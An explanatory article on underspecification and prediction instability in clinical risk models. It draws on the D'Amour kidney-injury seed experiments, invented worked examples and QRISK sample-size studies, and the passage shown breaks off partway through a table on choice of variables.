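# Underspecified models in clinical risk prediction and medical genomics: why good validation results do not settle how a model behaves in use

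## What does it mean for a clinical prediction model to be underspecified?

A procedure for building prediction models is underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on the standard test, but provides no way to tell which of them behaves as the application needs. In medicine, the problem affects models that estimate a patient's risk of kidney injury, sepsis or death from hospital records, and scores that estimate inherited risk from DNA. A hospital that adopts such a model gets one of the many that the procedure could have produced, and the others would have matched its published accuracy.

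### What the models use and what they produce

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. It contains medications, laboratory results, vital signs such as blood pressure, diagnosis codes and notes, nearly all with a date and time. The record describes both the patient's body and what the staff did. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. A raised white blood cell count appears in the record only if somebody orders the test.

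They then measured how well those decisions predict survival three years later, using data on 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered had a statistically significant association with survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests in a further comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm, because the patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick.

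Hospital routine constantly produces patterns of this kind. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff draw routine blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three to four hours later. A test at an unusual hour may well mean that someone is worried about the patient. Researchers at first took a 24-hour swing in the glucose levels of critically ill patients for a biological rhythm, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling the sicker patients more often. Models can predict well from such traces alone. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that, across about 42.9 million hospitalisations, models using only administrative data and care-team activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published benchmarks for full-record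 models.

A clinical prediction model turns a patient's data into a number, usually the probability that the patient has a disease now or will have some outcome within a stated time. It may be a regression equation with eight variables or a neural network with millions of adjustable weights. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone. A model's output is based on associations between predictors and outcomes in past patients. It is not the individual's true risk, as *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* stresses, and nobody can observe that risk, since a patient either has the outcome or does not.

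The genomic counterpart is the polygenic risk score (PRS), a weighted sum of many genetic variants that estimates a person's inherited susceptibility to a disease or trait.

### How developers test a model

Developers cannot judge a model on the same patients they used to build it, because a flexible model will fit chance patterns in that group. Using data from a trauma trial, Collins and colleagues built models on small samples and scored each one on its own sample. The scores ranged from about 0.7 to just under 1, compared with a large-sample value of 0.815.

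The usual remedy is held-out validation, which tests the model on patients kept out of training but drawn from the same population. The simplest version splits the data at random. Collins and colleagues advise against this because it wastes data when the sample is small and adds little when it is large. They prefer methods that reuse the whole dataset, such as cross-validation. The choice matters little here, because in every version the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. In external validation, by contrast, researchers apply a finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place, period or population.

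Validation of a clinical prediction model relies mostly on two measures, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or c-statistic) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

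A model can rank patients well by risk and still misestimate the risk for some of them. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to develop it. Its AUROC was 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, but the model overestimated the risk of death when it predicted a risk above 0.2. Whether this matters depends on the decision threshold, the predicted risk above which staff flag or treat a patient. Riley and colleagues thought the model might still be useful because the relevant thresholds are probably lower, around 0.05 to 0.1, where its calibration was very good.

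These are all summaries over groups of patients, and held-out validation computes them on patients treated under the routines of the hospitals that supplied the training data. A model can therefore score very well while depending on a pattern that holds only under those routines.

### The definition

A large team based mostly at Google named this gap and described it formally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper starts from the pipeline, which the journal version (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. That includes preparing the data, choosing the type of model and setting the details of training.

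Let X be a patient's record and Y the outcome. The developer fixes a class F of candidate models, for instance all logistic regressions on a given list of variables, or all neural networks with a given layout. A loss function ℓ puts a penalty on each prediction according to how far it lies from what happened. The pipeline then looks for a model f in F with a low expected loss

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

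where the average runs over P, the distribution that the training patients came from. Held-out validation estimates R(f) on fresh patients from P. A good result therefore supports a promise about average performance on future patients from P, and about nothing else.

Often no single model wins. Many members of F come so close to the lowest loss that validation cannot separate them, and these form the near-optimal set, which D'Amour and colleagues write as F*. They leave "near-optimal" informal. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, make the idea explicit for loss measured on test patients by adding a tolerance ε, so that a model belongs to the set if

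loss of f ≤ lowest loss in the class + ε.

A pipeline is underspecified when it could return any of many members of F*. This becomes a problem when those members behave differently on patients who do not come from P, because the pipeline does not select for the ones that behave well. An arbitrary detail then determines which member is returned. Often this is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. In their plain-language account, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements that builders have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

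Simple models can be underspecified too, not just neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine that difference, but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 a day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 a day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But the epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and below 5% in the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

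### A worked example: the evening blood test

The same thing can happen with two columns of a hospital record. The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, and a rising level is a warning of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In the US veterans' records that D'Amour and colleagues studied, most patients had creatinine measured in the morning as part of a routine panel, while those who needed closer watching might also have it measured at other times. Earlier work cited by Agniel and colleagues found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this pattern.

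Suppose a model is trained on data from a hospital with 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have rising creatinine. Of those 1,000, 200 develop kidney injury (20%). Of the other 9,000, 180 do (2%). The staff order an evening blood test for all 1,000 patients with rising creatinine and no one else.

Model A uses the creatinine trend, and Model B uses only whether someone ordered an evening test. Both assign a risk of 20% to the same 1,000 people and 2% to the same 9,000. Both are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.72. No held-out validation at this hospital, however large, can distinguish them, because they make the same prediction for every patient.

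A second hospital, with the same mix of patients, adopts one of these models. This hospital gives every patient an evening blood test. The decision threshold is 10%.

| | Training hospital | Hospital that tests everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (creatinine) | flags 1,000 patients; 200 develop kidney injury (20%) | flags 1,000 patients; 200 develop kidney injury (20%) |
| Model B (evening test) | flags 1,000 patients; 200 develop kidney injury (20%) | flags 10,000 patients; 380 develop kidney injury (3.8%) |

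Model A works as before, but Model B now gives every patient a risk of 20%, so its AUROC has dropped to 0.5 and its alarms carry no information.

A and B are only the two ends of a range. Write C = 1 for rising creatinine and T = 1 for an evening test, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression, which adds up its inputs on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk), has the form

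log-odds of kidney injury = −3.89 + a·C + b·T.

At the training hospital C and T are always equal, so the data determine only the sum a + b, which is about 2.51. Model A assigns the whole sum to a and model B assigns it all to b, but any other split validates equally well. A model that splits it evenly gives the 9,000 lower-risk patients at the second hospital a predicted risk of 6.7%, when their actual rate is 2%. That model still ranks patients correctly, so its AUROC stays at 0.72 and only a calibration check would reveal the error. If b is more than about two-thirds of the sum, the predicted risk for these 9,000 patients exceeds the 10% threshold and the model flags everyone.

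More data from the training hospital would not help. Even a million more patients would leave C and T equal, because none would have one signal without the other. D'Amour and colleagues therefore connect underspecification to a failure of positivity, the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination has some chance of occurring. In real records the two signals overlap heavily but not perfectly. This makes the example less clear-cut, but the difficulty remains. D'Amour and colleagues found that how much a working kidney-injury model depended on such signals varied with its random seed.

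### How it differs from structural mismatch

The more familiar explanation for a model that fails in a new place is structural mismatch, a difference between training and use that harms even the best model the training data could support. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. Those doctors may have used information that the photographs do not contain. If so, the most accurate model for that set of photographs has to use the ink. In practice there would be no ink, because the model is meant to help doctors make the judgement that the ink records.

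The evening test would be a case of structural mismatch if nurses at the training hospital had also ordered it for patients who looked unwell in ways the record does not capture. The order would then help predict kidney injury even after accounting for creatinine. Every model with the best attainable accuracy would use the order, and would therefore give wrong predictions at the hospital that tests everyone.

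One can distinguish structural mismatch from underspecification by training the model several times with only the random seed changed, confirming that the held-out results agree, and then applying a stress test, which uses chosen or altered inputs to check a behaviour that held-out validation does not. If structural mismatch is the only cause, performance should drop by a similar amount in every model, because the training data led them all to the same defect. If the pipeline is underspecified, the models should differ widely, with some failing badly and others hardly at all. The failure of a single model at a single new site is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

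D'Amour and Heller report such a spread in medical imaging. They trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the seed. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' performance varied more widely than one would expect from standard validation. D'Amour and colleagues also derived the effect mathematically for a simple network with random, untrained weights in its first layer. Two such networks with different random weights have indistinguishable error on the training distribution. For either network, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error but barely affects the other's. The analysts tailored that shift to the network, so the result proves that such weak spots exist and differ between equally good models, but not that moving a model between hospitals would expose them.

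Under structural mismatch, forcing a model to drop the misleading signal lowers its held-out accuracy, whereas under underspecification a model that behaves better, such as model A, is already available with no loss of held-out accuracy.

### Rashomon, predictive multiplicity and prediction instability

Statisticians had noticed much of this long before 2020. Breiman (2001) observed that many different equations of the same type can fit the same data with about the same lowest error. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and generally many of the resulting regressions have an error within 1% of the lowest, though they differ in which variables appear to matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times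 on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman was concerned that if several equations fit equally well, we cannot claim that any particular one describes how the data arose.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) say that a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. They argue for counting slightly less accurate models as competitors, since a model that is slightly worse on the training data may be the best one in use. In a well-known dataset on criminal reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of individuals. Their definition covers yes-or-no predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic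 Classification* (2022) extends it to risk estimates, which can conflict even when the yes-or-no predictions agree. Anyone using the extended definition must choose how large a gap counts as a conflict, such as 5% or 30%.

Underspecification overlaps with both ideas, and *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) treats it as a cause of predictive multiplicity. In the evening test example, however, the Rashomon effect occurs without predictive multiplicity at the training hospital, because models A and B rely on different variables but agree on every patient there. The models disagree only when the patients or the routines change. D'Amour and colleagues focus on this situation. They hold the training data and the model specification fixed, vary choices that do not affect held-out performance, and examine behaviour outside the training distribution.

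Prediction instability, a term from medical statistics, instead describes how predictions change when the data change. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) fix the population, method and sample size, and ask how much a person's predicted risk would change if the developers had drawn a different sample. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) borrow the phrase "example model" for the model a single study produces, as a reminder that another sample would have produced a different one. Miller and Blume measure how much predicted risk changes between samples and, separately, how much it still changes when the patients stay the same and only the random seed differs.

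Larger samples reduce the instability that comes from sampling, but they don't separate the evening test from rising creatinine. Redeveloping the model on new groups of 10,000 patients from the training hospital would usually shift the 20% estimate by no more than two or three percentage points, and the evening test would still coincide with rising creatinine in every group.

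## What happened when one kidney-injury model was trained fifteen times?

In 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues built it from the records of 703,782 adult patients. D'Amour and colleagues later used the same model and data to test how much a hospital prediction model can change when developers retrain it.

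The Tomašev model is a recurrent neural network. It processes a patient's record in order and carries a running summary, its internal state, from each step to the next. Each day has four six-hour steps, plus a fifth for entries with no recorded time, and the network updates its estimate of the patient's risk at each step. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* reports an AUROC of 0.934 for kidney injury within 24 hours and 0.921 within 48 hours. The model predicted 55.8% of all episodes in hospital and 90.2% of those that went on to need dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one. The review cautions that these results came from a large and heavily processed dataset.

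### The time of a blood test as a clue

The record contains physiological signals, such as the creatinine level, and operational signals, such as when staff draw blood and which other tests they order with it. In the invented example of the evening blood test, Model B relied entirely on an operational signal.

The same pattern appears in the VA records, but it is weaker. The table gives D'Amour and colleagues' figures for the test data, where each patient counts once for every six-hour window.

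| | Midnight–6 am | 6 am–noon | Noon–6 pm | 6 pm–midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows with kidney injury | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Windows with a creatinine test | 3.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Kidney injury among windows with a creatinine test | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Kidney injury is about equally common at every hour, but staff take about four-fifths of creatinine tests before noon, and they are more often worried about the patients they test in the evening. A network can therefore learn to raise its risk estimate whenever a creatinine result arrives in the evening, whatever the result. The number of blood tests also differs clearly between the first and second halves of the day, which helps the network infer the time.

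### Fifteen networks and two altered datasets

D'Amour and colleagues trained fifteen recurrent networks on the VA data, five of each of three types: the simple recurrent unit (SRU), the update gate recurrent network (UGRNN) and long short-term memory (LSTM). The types differ in the rule for what the internal state keeps from earlier steps. The five networks of each type differed only in their random seed. None of the fifteen is an exact copy of the published model, whose best version used a fourth type.

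The researchers then scored every network on the ordinary test data and on two altered versions of it. The first version shifted the time of day recorded for a patient's data but kept the medical content the same. The second also shifted the time, and it removed blood tests not directly related to the kidneys. Where staff had measured creatinine, the network received only the results of the CHEM-7, a standard panel of seven blood tests that includes creatinine. Both alterations leave the creatinine values unchanged, so a network that relies mainly on kidney physiology should give much the same predictions as before.

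The score is the normalised area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of kidney injuries that the alerts catch. Lowering the decision threshold catches more injuries but usually adds false alerts, and the curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The measure is more demanding than AUROC for an outcome present in only 2.3% of windows, because there are so many healthy patients that a model can rank the great majority of them correctly and still raise several false alerts for each correct one. Normalising adjusts the area for how common the outcome is, and a perfect model scores 100.

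### The overall scores barely move

The alterations slightly lowered the scores and spread them slightly further apart. The next table covers midnight to 6 am. Its averages are calculated from the scores D'Amour and colleagues list for each network.

| | Original data | Time shifted | Time shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU, average of five | 34.7 | 33.7 | 32.5 |
| UGRNN, average of five | 34.7 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
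| LSTM, average of five | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Gap between best and worst of the fifteen | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

The gap between the best and worst networks grew by three-quarters of a point on a 100-point scale, and by 0.5 to 0.6 points in the other three windows. No hospital would notice a difference of that size. The gap also widened less consistently among windows with a creatinine test, where the time of the test should matter most. For evening tests, it narrowed from 2.14 to 1.92.

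Much of the widening in the table comes from the type of network. The SRU and UGRNN networks score about the same on the original data, so a developer relying on held-out validation would have no reason to prefer either. After both alterations, every UGRNN network scores higher than every SRU network. This is a mild form of underspecification, because an apparently neutral design choice determines how well the model performs after a change of routine. The LSTM networks lead in all three columns, so a developer who picked the highest held-out score would have chosen one of them and avoided the largest losses. Among the five LSTM networks, which differ only in their seed, the gap grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

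All fifteen networks performed worse in this window, by between 1.1 and 2.5 points. A loss common to every network suggests structural mismatch, but part of it may be due to lost medical information. Liver tests and blood counts can show how ill a patient is, so removing them takes away some of that information along with the traces of clinical routine.

The scores reported for the whole test population conflict with the pattern within each window. The preprint's main text gives a range of 34.59 to 36.61 on the original data, a gap of 2.02 points. The appendix gives gaps of only 1.47 after the time shift and 1.74 after both alterations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the networks agreed more closely after the data changed, whereas within each window they agreed less.

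The lower end of the original range looks about a point too low. On the altered data, each network's score for the whole population is within about 0.1 of the average of its scores in the four windows. Averaging the four window scores on the original data gives a range of roughly 35.5 to 36.6, or about 1.1 points. With that range, the widening would be consistent across the results. The effect on overall performance is still small.

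### Similar scores, different patients

An overall score can stay almost the same while many individual predictions change, because a new alert for one patient may offset a lost alert for another. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared two LSTM networks that differed only in their seed. In windows with a creatinine test, they counted the decisions that switched between "at risk" and "not at risk" of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. They applied both alterations, changing the time of day and reducing the set of blood tests.

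The figures below are for tests originally taken between midnight and 6 am. "Shared" means both networks changed their decision in the same direction for the same patient at the same time.

| New time of day | Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–6 am (same window) | Alerts lost | 1,417 | 1,560 | 570 |
| | Alerts gained | 251 | 285 | 31 |
| Noon–6 pm | Alerts lost | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
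| | Alerts gained | 394 | 764 | 103 |

When the records moved to the afternoon, the first network lost 1,400 alerts and the second lost 1,206, but only 423 of these were the same. The new alerts overlapped even less. Across all sixteen combinations of original and new window, the networks lost 15,676 and 16,303 alerts in total, with 6,112 in common, and gained 4,244 and 4,631, with 770 in common. Although the two networks had nearly identical held-out scores, a change in hospital routine would have altered the care of largely different patients under each.

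The records that stayed in the same window help to separate the effects of the two alterations. They lost about as many alerts as the records that moved to the afternoon, so the missing blood tests probably account for most of the losses. The time of day had a clearer effect on new alerts. The first network produced 143 more new alerts for the records that moved to the afternoon than for those that stayed, and the second produced 479 more. An increase is expected, because afternoon creatinine tests are associated with higher risk in the training data. If the groups of records are of similar size, the second network, which differed from the first only in its seed, reacted more than three times as strongly to the time of day.

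The small overlap is weaker evidence than it appears, because two networks can lose the same alert only if both raised it, and networks with different seeds will disagree about some borderline patients before anyone alters the data. A patient may score just above the threshold in one network and just below it in the other. A small shift in both sets of scores would then change different decisions even if the networks used the time of day in the same way. Counting only the patients whom both networks flagged before the alterations would measure the effect of the alterations alone.

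The changes are also a small fraction of all decisions. The test data contain 332,743 creatinine tests taken between midnight and 6 am, and no entry in the table exceeds 1,560. But most of those tests belong to patients who were never close to an alert, so the number of alerts that appear or disappear is more useful to a ward that acts on them.

### Training without the time of day

If time of day is an unreliable clue, the obvious response is to remove it. D'Amour and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment, training another LSTM network without the timestamp. It scored 0.368 (36.8 on the scale above), compared with a stated range of 0.346 to 0.366 for the fifteen networks that had the timestamp, so removing it did not reduce held-out performance.

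They then tested whether the new network still encoded the time of day. They trained a small additional predictor to estimate the time from the network's internal state, leaving the network itself unchanged so that the predictor could use only information already in it. The predictor was right 85% of the time. If it was choosing among the four six-hour windows, guessing would have been right about 25% of the time.

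The network evidently infers the hour from other inputs. For instance, a large batch of results suggests the morning round, while a single repeated test suggests a later hour. D'Amour and colleagues call this collinearity, where several inputs carry overlapping information and training cannot separate them. In the worked example, two columns always matched, so deleting one would have solved the problem. In real records the same information is spread over many columns, so deleting the most obvious one leaves most of the information in place.

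This makes the result harder to interpret. The network lost only the timestamp and kept most of the misleading signal, whereas removing the whole signal without losing accuracy would normally point to underspecification. The experiment shows that the timestamp is redundant, but it doesn't show whether a network with no access to hospital routine would predict as well.

The 85% figure also does not establish that the network used the hour to predict kidney injury, because a network's internal state can hold information that has little influence on its output. The direct check would be to run the retrained network on the same altered data and see whether fewer decisions changed, but the appendix reports no such test. The test matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by constraining training, because a network prevented from inferring the hour in one way may infer it in another.

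### From simulated changes to real hospitals

D'Amour and colleagues simulated their changes on patients from the VA's own test data and did not try the fifteen networks at a second hospital. At another hospital, the patients, treatments and staff habits would change along with the timing of blood tests, and these other changes might add to the effect of timing or partly cancel it. The simulation can create records that no hospital would produce, such as a full set of routine morning tests stamped with an evening hour, so some decisions may have changed because the record was odd rather than because the routine was different. The data were also obfuscated, which makes it difficult to compare a changed decision with the patient's actual condition.

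In 2022, Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study that tested a version of the model at a different health system. They were concerned that only 6.38% of the original patients were women, and the model's developers had reported that it performed worse for women. Cao's team rebuilt parts of the model and evaluated it on 278,813 hospital stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*.

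Their version used 160 decision trees instead of a recurrent network. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and the model combines the trees' outputs into one risk. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) compares this version with a decision-tree model that DeepMind had also built. The study therefore tests the general approach and the VA data, and provides little evidence about how the published network would perform.

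The rebuilt model did worse for women at both health systems. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reports that the AUROC for stage 3 kidney injury, the most severe stage, was about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. The researchers then added ten more trees, trained on patients from Michigan, where the numbers of men and women were more evenly balanced. This improved overall performance at Michigan and largely closed the gap between the sexes there. Among veterans the gap grew slightly, with an AUROC of just under 0.83 for men and around 0.69 for women.

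If the only problem had been too few women in the training data, adding women should have helped in both places. The researchers also selected women at Michigan who resembled the women at the VA, and the model still performed differently in the two groups. They concluded that patient characteristics could not fully explain the difference, and that the VA probably treats women differently from men in ways that affect the record. This fits the concern about operational signals, but the researchers inferred it by elimination. They did not observe the care itself, and matching can only account for characteristics in the records.

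The Michigan study cannot show whether underspecification contributed to the gap, because it examined only one model and one extension of it. It did not train a set of equally accurate models to see whether some worked better for women. Another model trained on the same VA data might have had a smaller gap without being less accurate overall, or every such model might have had the same gap. According to Fierce Biotech, the VA was not using the model widely at the time and was still studying which models were suitable.

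In the more recent *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) externally validated other kidney-injury models at several hospitals and simulated continuous monitoring, the kind of use for which Tomašev and colleagues designed their model. Such a study can show how a finished model performs elsewhere. To find out how much of that performance depends on the seed, researchers would need to test several equally accurate versions of the model at the same hospitals.

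## How can equally accurate models give the same patient different risks?

The two kidney-injury networks that differed only in their seed had nearly identical scores, but a simulated change in hospital routine changed each network's decisions for a largely different set of patients. Equally accurate models can also disagree about patients at the hospital that supplied the training data, even without a change in routine, because AUROC and calibration both describe groups of patients.

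### What AUROC and calibration leave open

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a risk of 50% for everyone who stays well and between 50.2% and 50.3% for everyone who falls ill. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but the predicted risks are useless to a doctor. Small and large differences in risk can also affect AUROC equally. Ranking a patient with a 1.5% risk below one with a 1% risk can lower it as much as ranking a patient with a 20% risk below one with a 10% risk, although only the second pair are likely to need treatment.

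Calibration measures how well predicted risks match observed outcomes, but only on average across all patients given the same predicted risk. Some of those patients can be at higher risk than others, and another well-calibrated model can group patients differently, giving the same patient a different risk.

An invented example shows how much two such models can differ in the risk they give the same patient. Suppose two yes-or-no markers, X and Z, are independent and each is present in half of patients. A patient's true risk is 5%, plus 10 percentage points for each marker present. One model uses only X and the other uses only Z.

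| Markers present | Patients per 1,000 | True risk | Model using X | Model using Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| X only | 250 | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Z only | 250 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 250 | 25% | 20% | 20% |

The 500 patients with marker X have true risks of 15% or 25%, which average 20%. The model using X gives them all 20%, so it is perfectly calibrated for them. It gives the 500 patients without X their average risk of 10%, so it is perfectly calibrated for them too. Its AUROC is the probability that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk than a random patient who does not, counting ties as half. The patient with the outcome gets the higher risk in 35% of such pairs and the lower risk in 16%, and the rest are ties, so the AUROC is 0.60. By symmetry, all these figures are the same for the model using Z.

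At a decision threshold of 15%, each model flags 500 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome. But the models disagree about every patient with exactly one marker, and these patients are half of the total.

A model that uses both markers gives every patient the true risk and has an AUROC of 0.65, higher than either single-marker model. Here the disagreement between the single-marker models was a sign that each lacked information. In the evening blood test example, the two models agreed on every patient at the training hospital, so there was no disagreement to alert the developer. With real records, developers seldom know whether a useful marker is missing.

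More information does not lead to a single correct risk for each person, however. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, explain this using the reference class problem from philosophy. A patient belongs to many groups, depending on which characteristics one considers, and each group has its own rate of the outcome. For example, suppose the risk is 20% among everyone with characteristic X, 10% among everyone without characteristic Z, and 15% among everyone with X but not Z. A patient with X but not Z belongs to all three groups. Each figure is correct for its group, although the 15% figure uses the most information.

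### Finite data and the four levels of stability

Models that use the same variables can also disagree, because each learns its weights from a limited number of patients. Riley and Collins describe this prediction instability at four levels: the mean predicted risk, the distribution of predicted risks, the predictions for subgroups and the predictions for individuals.

Riley and Collins demonstrated the levels in a simulation, where the true risks are known. Half of the simulated population has the outcome, and one predictor determines each person's risk. The developer does not know this and also considers ten noise variables. The model is a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks the predictors' weights and sets some to zero. They built 1,000 models, each on a different random sample, and applied them all to the same 100,000 people.

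With samples of 100 patients, 95% of the models had a mean predicted risk between 0.42 and 0.58, compared with a true value of 0.5. The shape of the distribution of predicted risks differed noticeably between models. For a subgroup with low values of the predictor, the mean risk varied mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Predictions for individuals varied most. One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predicted risks from 0.14 to 0.85.

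Samples of 5,000 narrowed the range of mean risks to 0.49–0.51 and kept predictions for a person with a true risk of 0.5 within about 0.1 of that value. With samples of 385, the minimum size a published formula recommends for this case, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but individual predictions still varied widely. This result is more worrying because the formula is designed to stabilise the mean and the distribution, so developers can follow it and still produce a model that is unreliable for individual patients.

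Riley and colleagues use the word "multiverse" for all the models that other samples would have produced. Developers have only one sample, so they approximate other samples by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from their own data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then redevelop the model on it. Riley and colleagues did this 500 times with data on heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days.

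When models were redeveloped using data from all 40,830 patients, someone whose original predicted risk of death was 0.2 received risks between 0.15 and 0.25. With a random subset of 500 patients, the risks ranged from about 0 to 0.8. The difference was not apparent from AUROC, which was 0.80 for the original model built on the full data and 0.82 for the one built on 500 patients. Of the redeveloped small-sample models, 95% had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82. Some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below a decision threshold of 0.1 in another model.

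Developers' choices affect how much a model's predictions vary when it is redeveloped on a small sample. Riley and Collins built several models on 752 of these heart attack patients, again the recommended minimum. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With the software's default settings, redeveloping the forest changed a patient's predicted risk by 4.7 percentage points on average. Limiting the depth of each tree to three reduced this to 1.9 points, the same as for a LASSO regression. When they set aside 300 of the 752 patients to correct the forest's calibration, the average change rose to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the trees.

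### Sample size in English primary care

A group based mostly at the University of Manchester studied the problem on a much larger scale using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of anonymised records from general practices. Their models are based on QRISK, which general practitioners in England use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke. At the time, national guidance recommended considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at a risk of 10%.

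Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, treated about 1.9 million women and 1.8 million men as the whole population. They drew 1,000 samples from it at each of several sizes and fitted the same nine-variable model to every sample. They calculated risks for a separate group of patients registered in January 2016. They measured discrimination with Harrell's C-statistic, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk has the event sooner.

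The C-statistics and spreads in the table are for women. A patient's spread is the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of her 1,000 predicted risks, and the table gives the median spread across patients. The risk groups come from a model built on the whole population.

| Patients per model | C-statistic (middle 95% of models) | Spread for a patient at 9–10% | Chance that a patient at 14–15% falls below 10% |
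|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 0.802–0.864 | 14.4 points | 26.9% |
| 2,954 | 0.856–0.867 | 9.6 points | 16.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.865–0.868 | 5.2 points | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.867–0.868 | 2.3 points | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.868 | 1.6 points | under 0.01% |

Several heart disease scores in use come from samples of around 10,000 or fewer. At that size, the C-statistic hardly varied between models, but the predicted risk for a typical patient close to the threshold still had a spread of about five percentage points.

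A developer who selects models by their validation results would still be left with most of the disagreement. When Pate and colleagues kept only the top third of the 10,000-patient models by C-statistic, the spread in predicted risks shrank by 18–19%. Keeping the third whose average predicted risk was closest to that of the whole-population model reduced it by only 8–9%.

The choice of model made little difference to the population as a whole. Pate and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts the true cases a model flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. For women, net benefit was between 0.021 and 0.022 in almost all of the 10,000-patient models.

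With 100,000 patients, sampling caused so little disagreement that almost nobody at 14–15% risk would have crossed the threshold. QRISK3, the latest version in these studies, was built from the records of nearly 8 million people. Enough data can therefore largely remove disagreement due to sampling when a model has a modest number of variables and the outcome is fairly common.

### Choice of variables

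Other disagreements remain even in samples of millions. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used records from 3.86 million patients. For women whose predicted risk was between 9% and 10%, the 95% confidence interval ran on average from 9.1% to 9.9%. This interval covers only sampling uncertainty, given the chosen model. The researchers then added information in steps and recorded where the middle 95% of these women's risks fell.

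| Information in the model | Range of predicted risks |
|---|---|
| Variables from QRISK2 | 9–10% |
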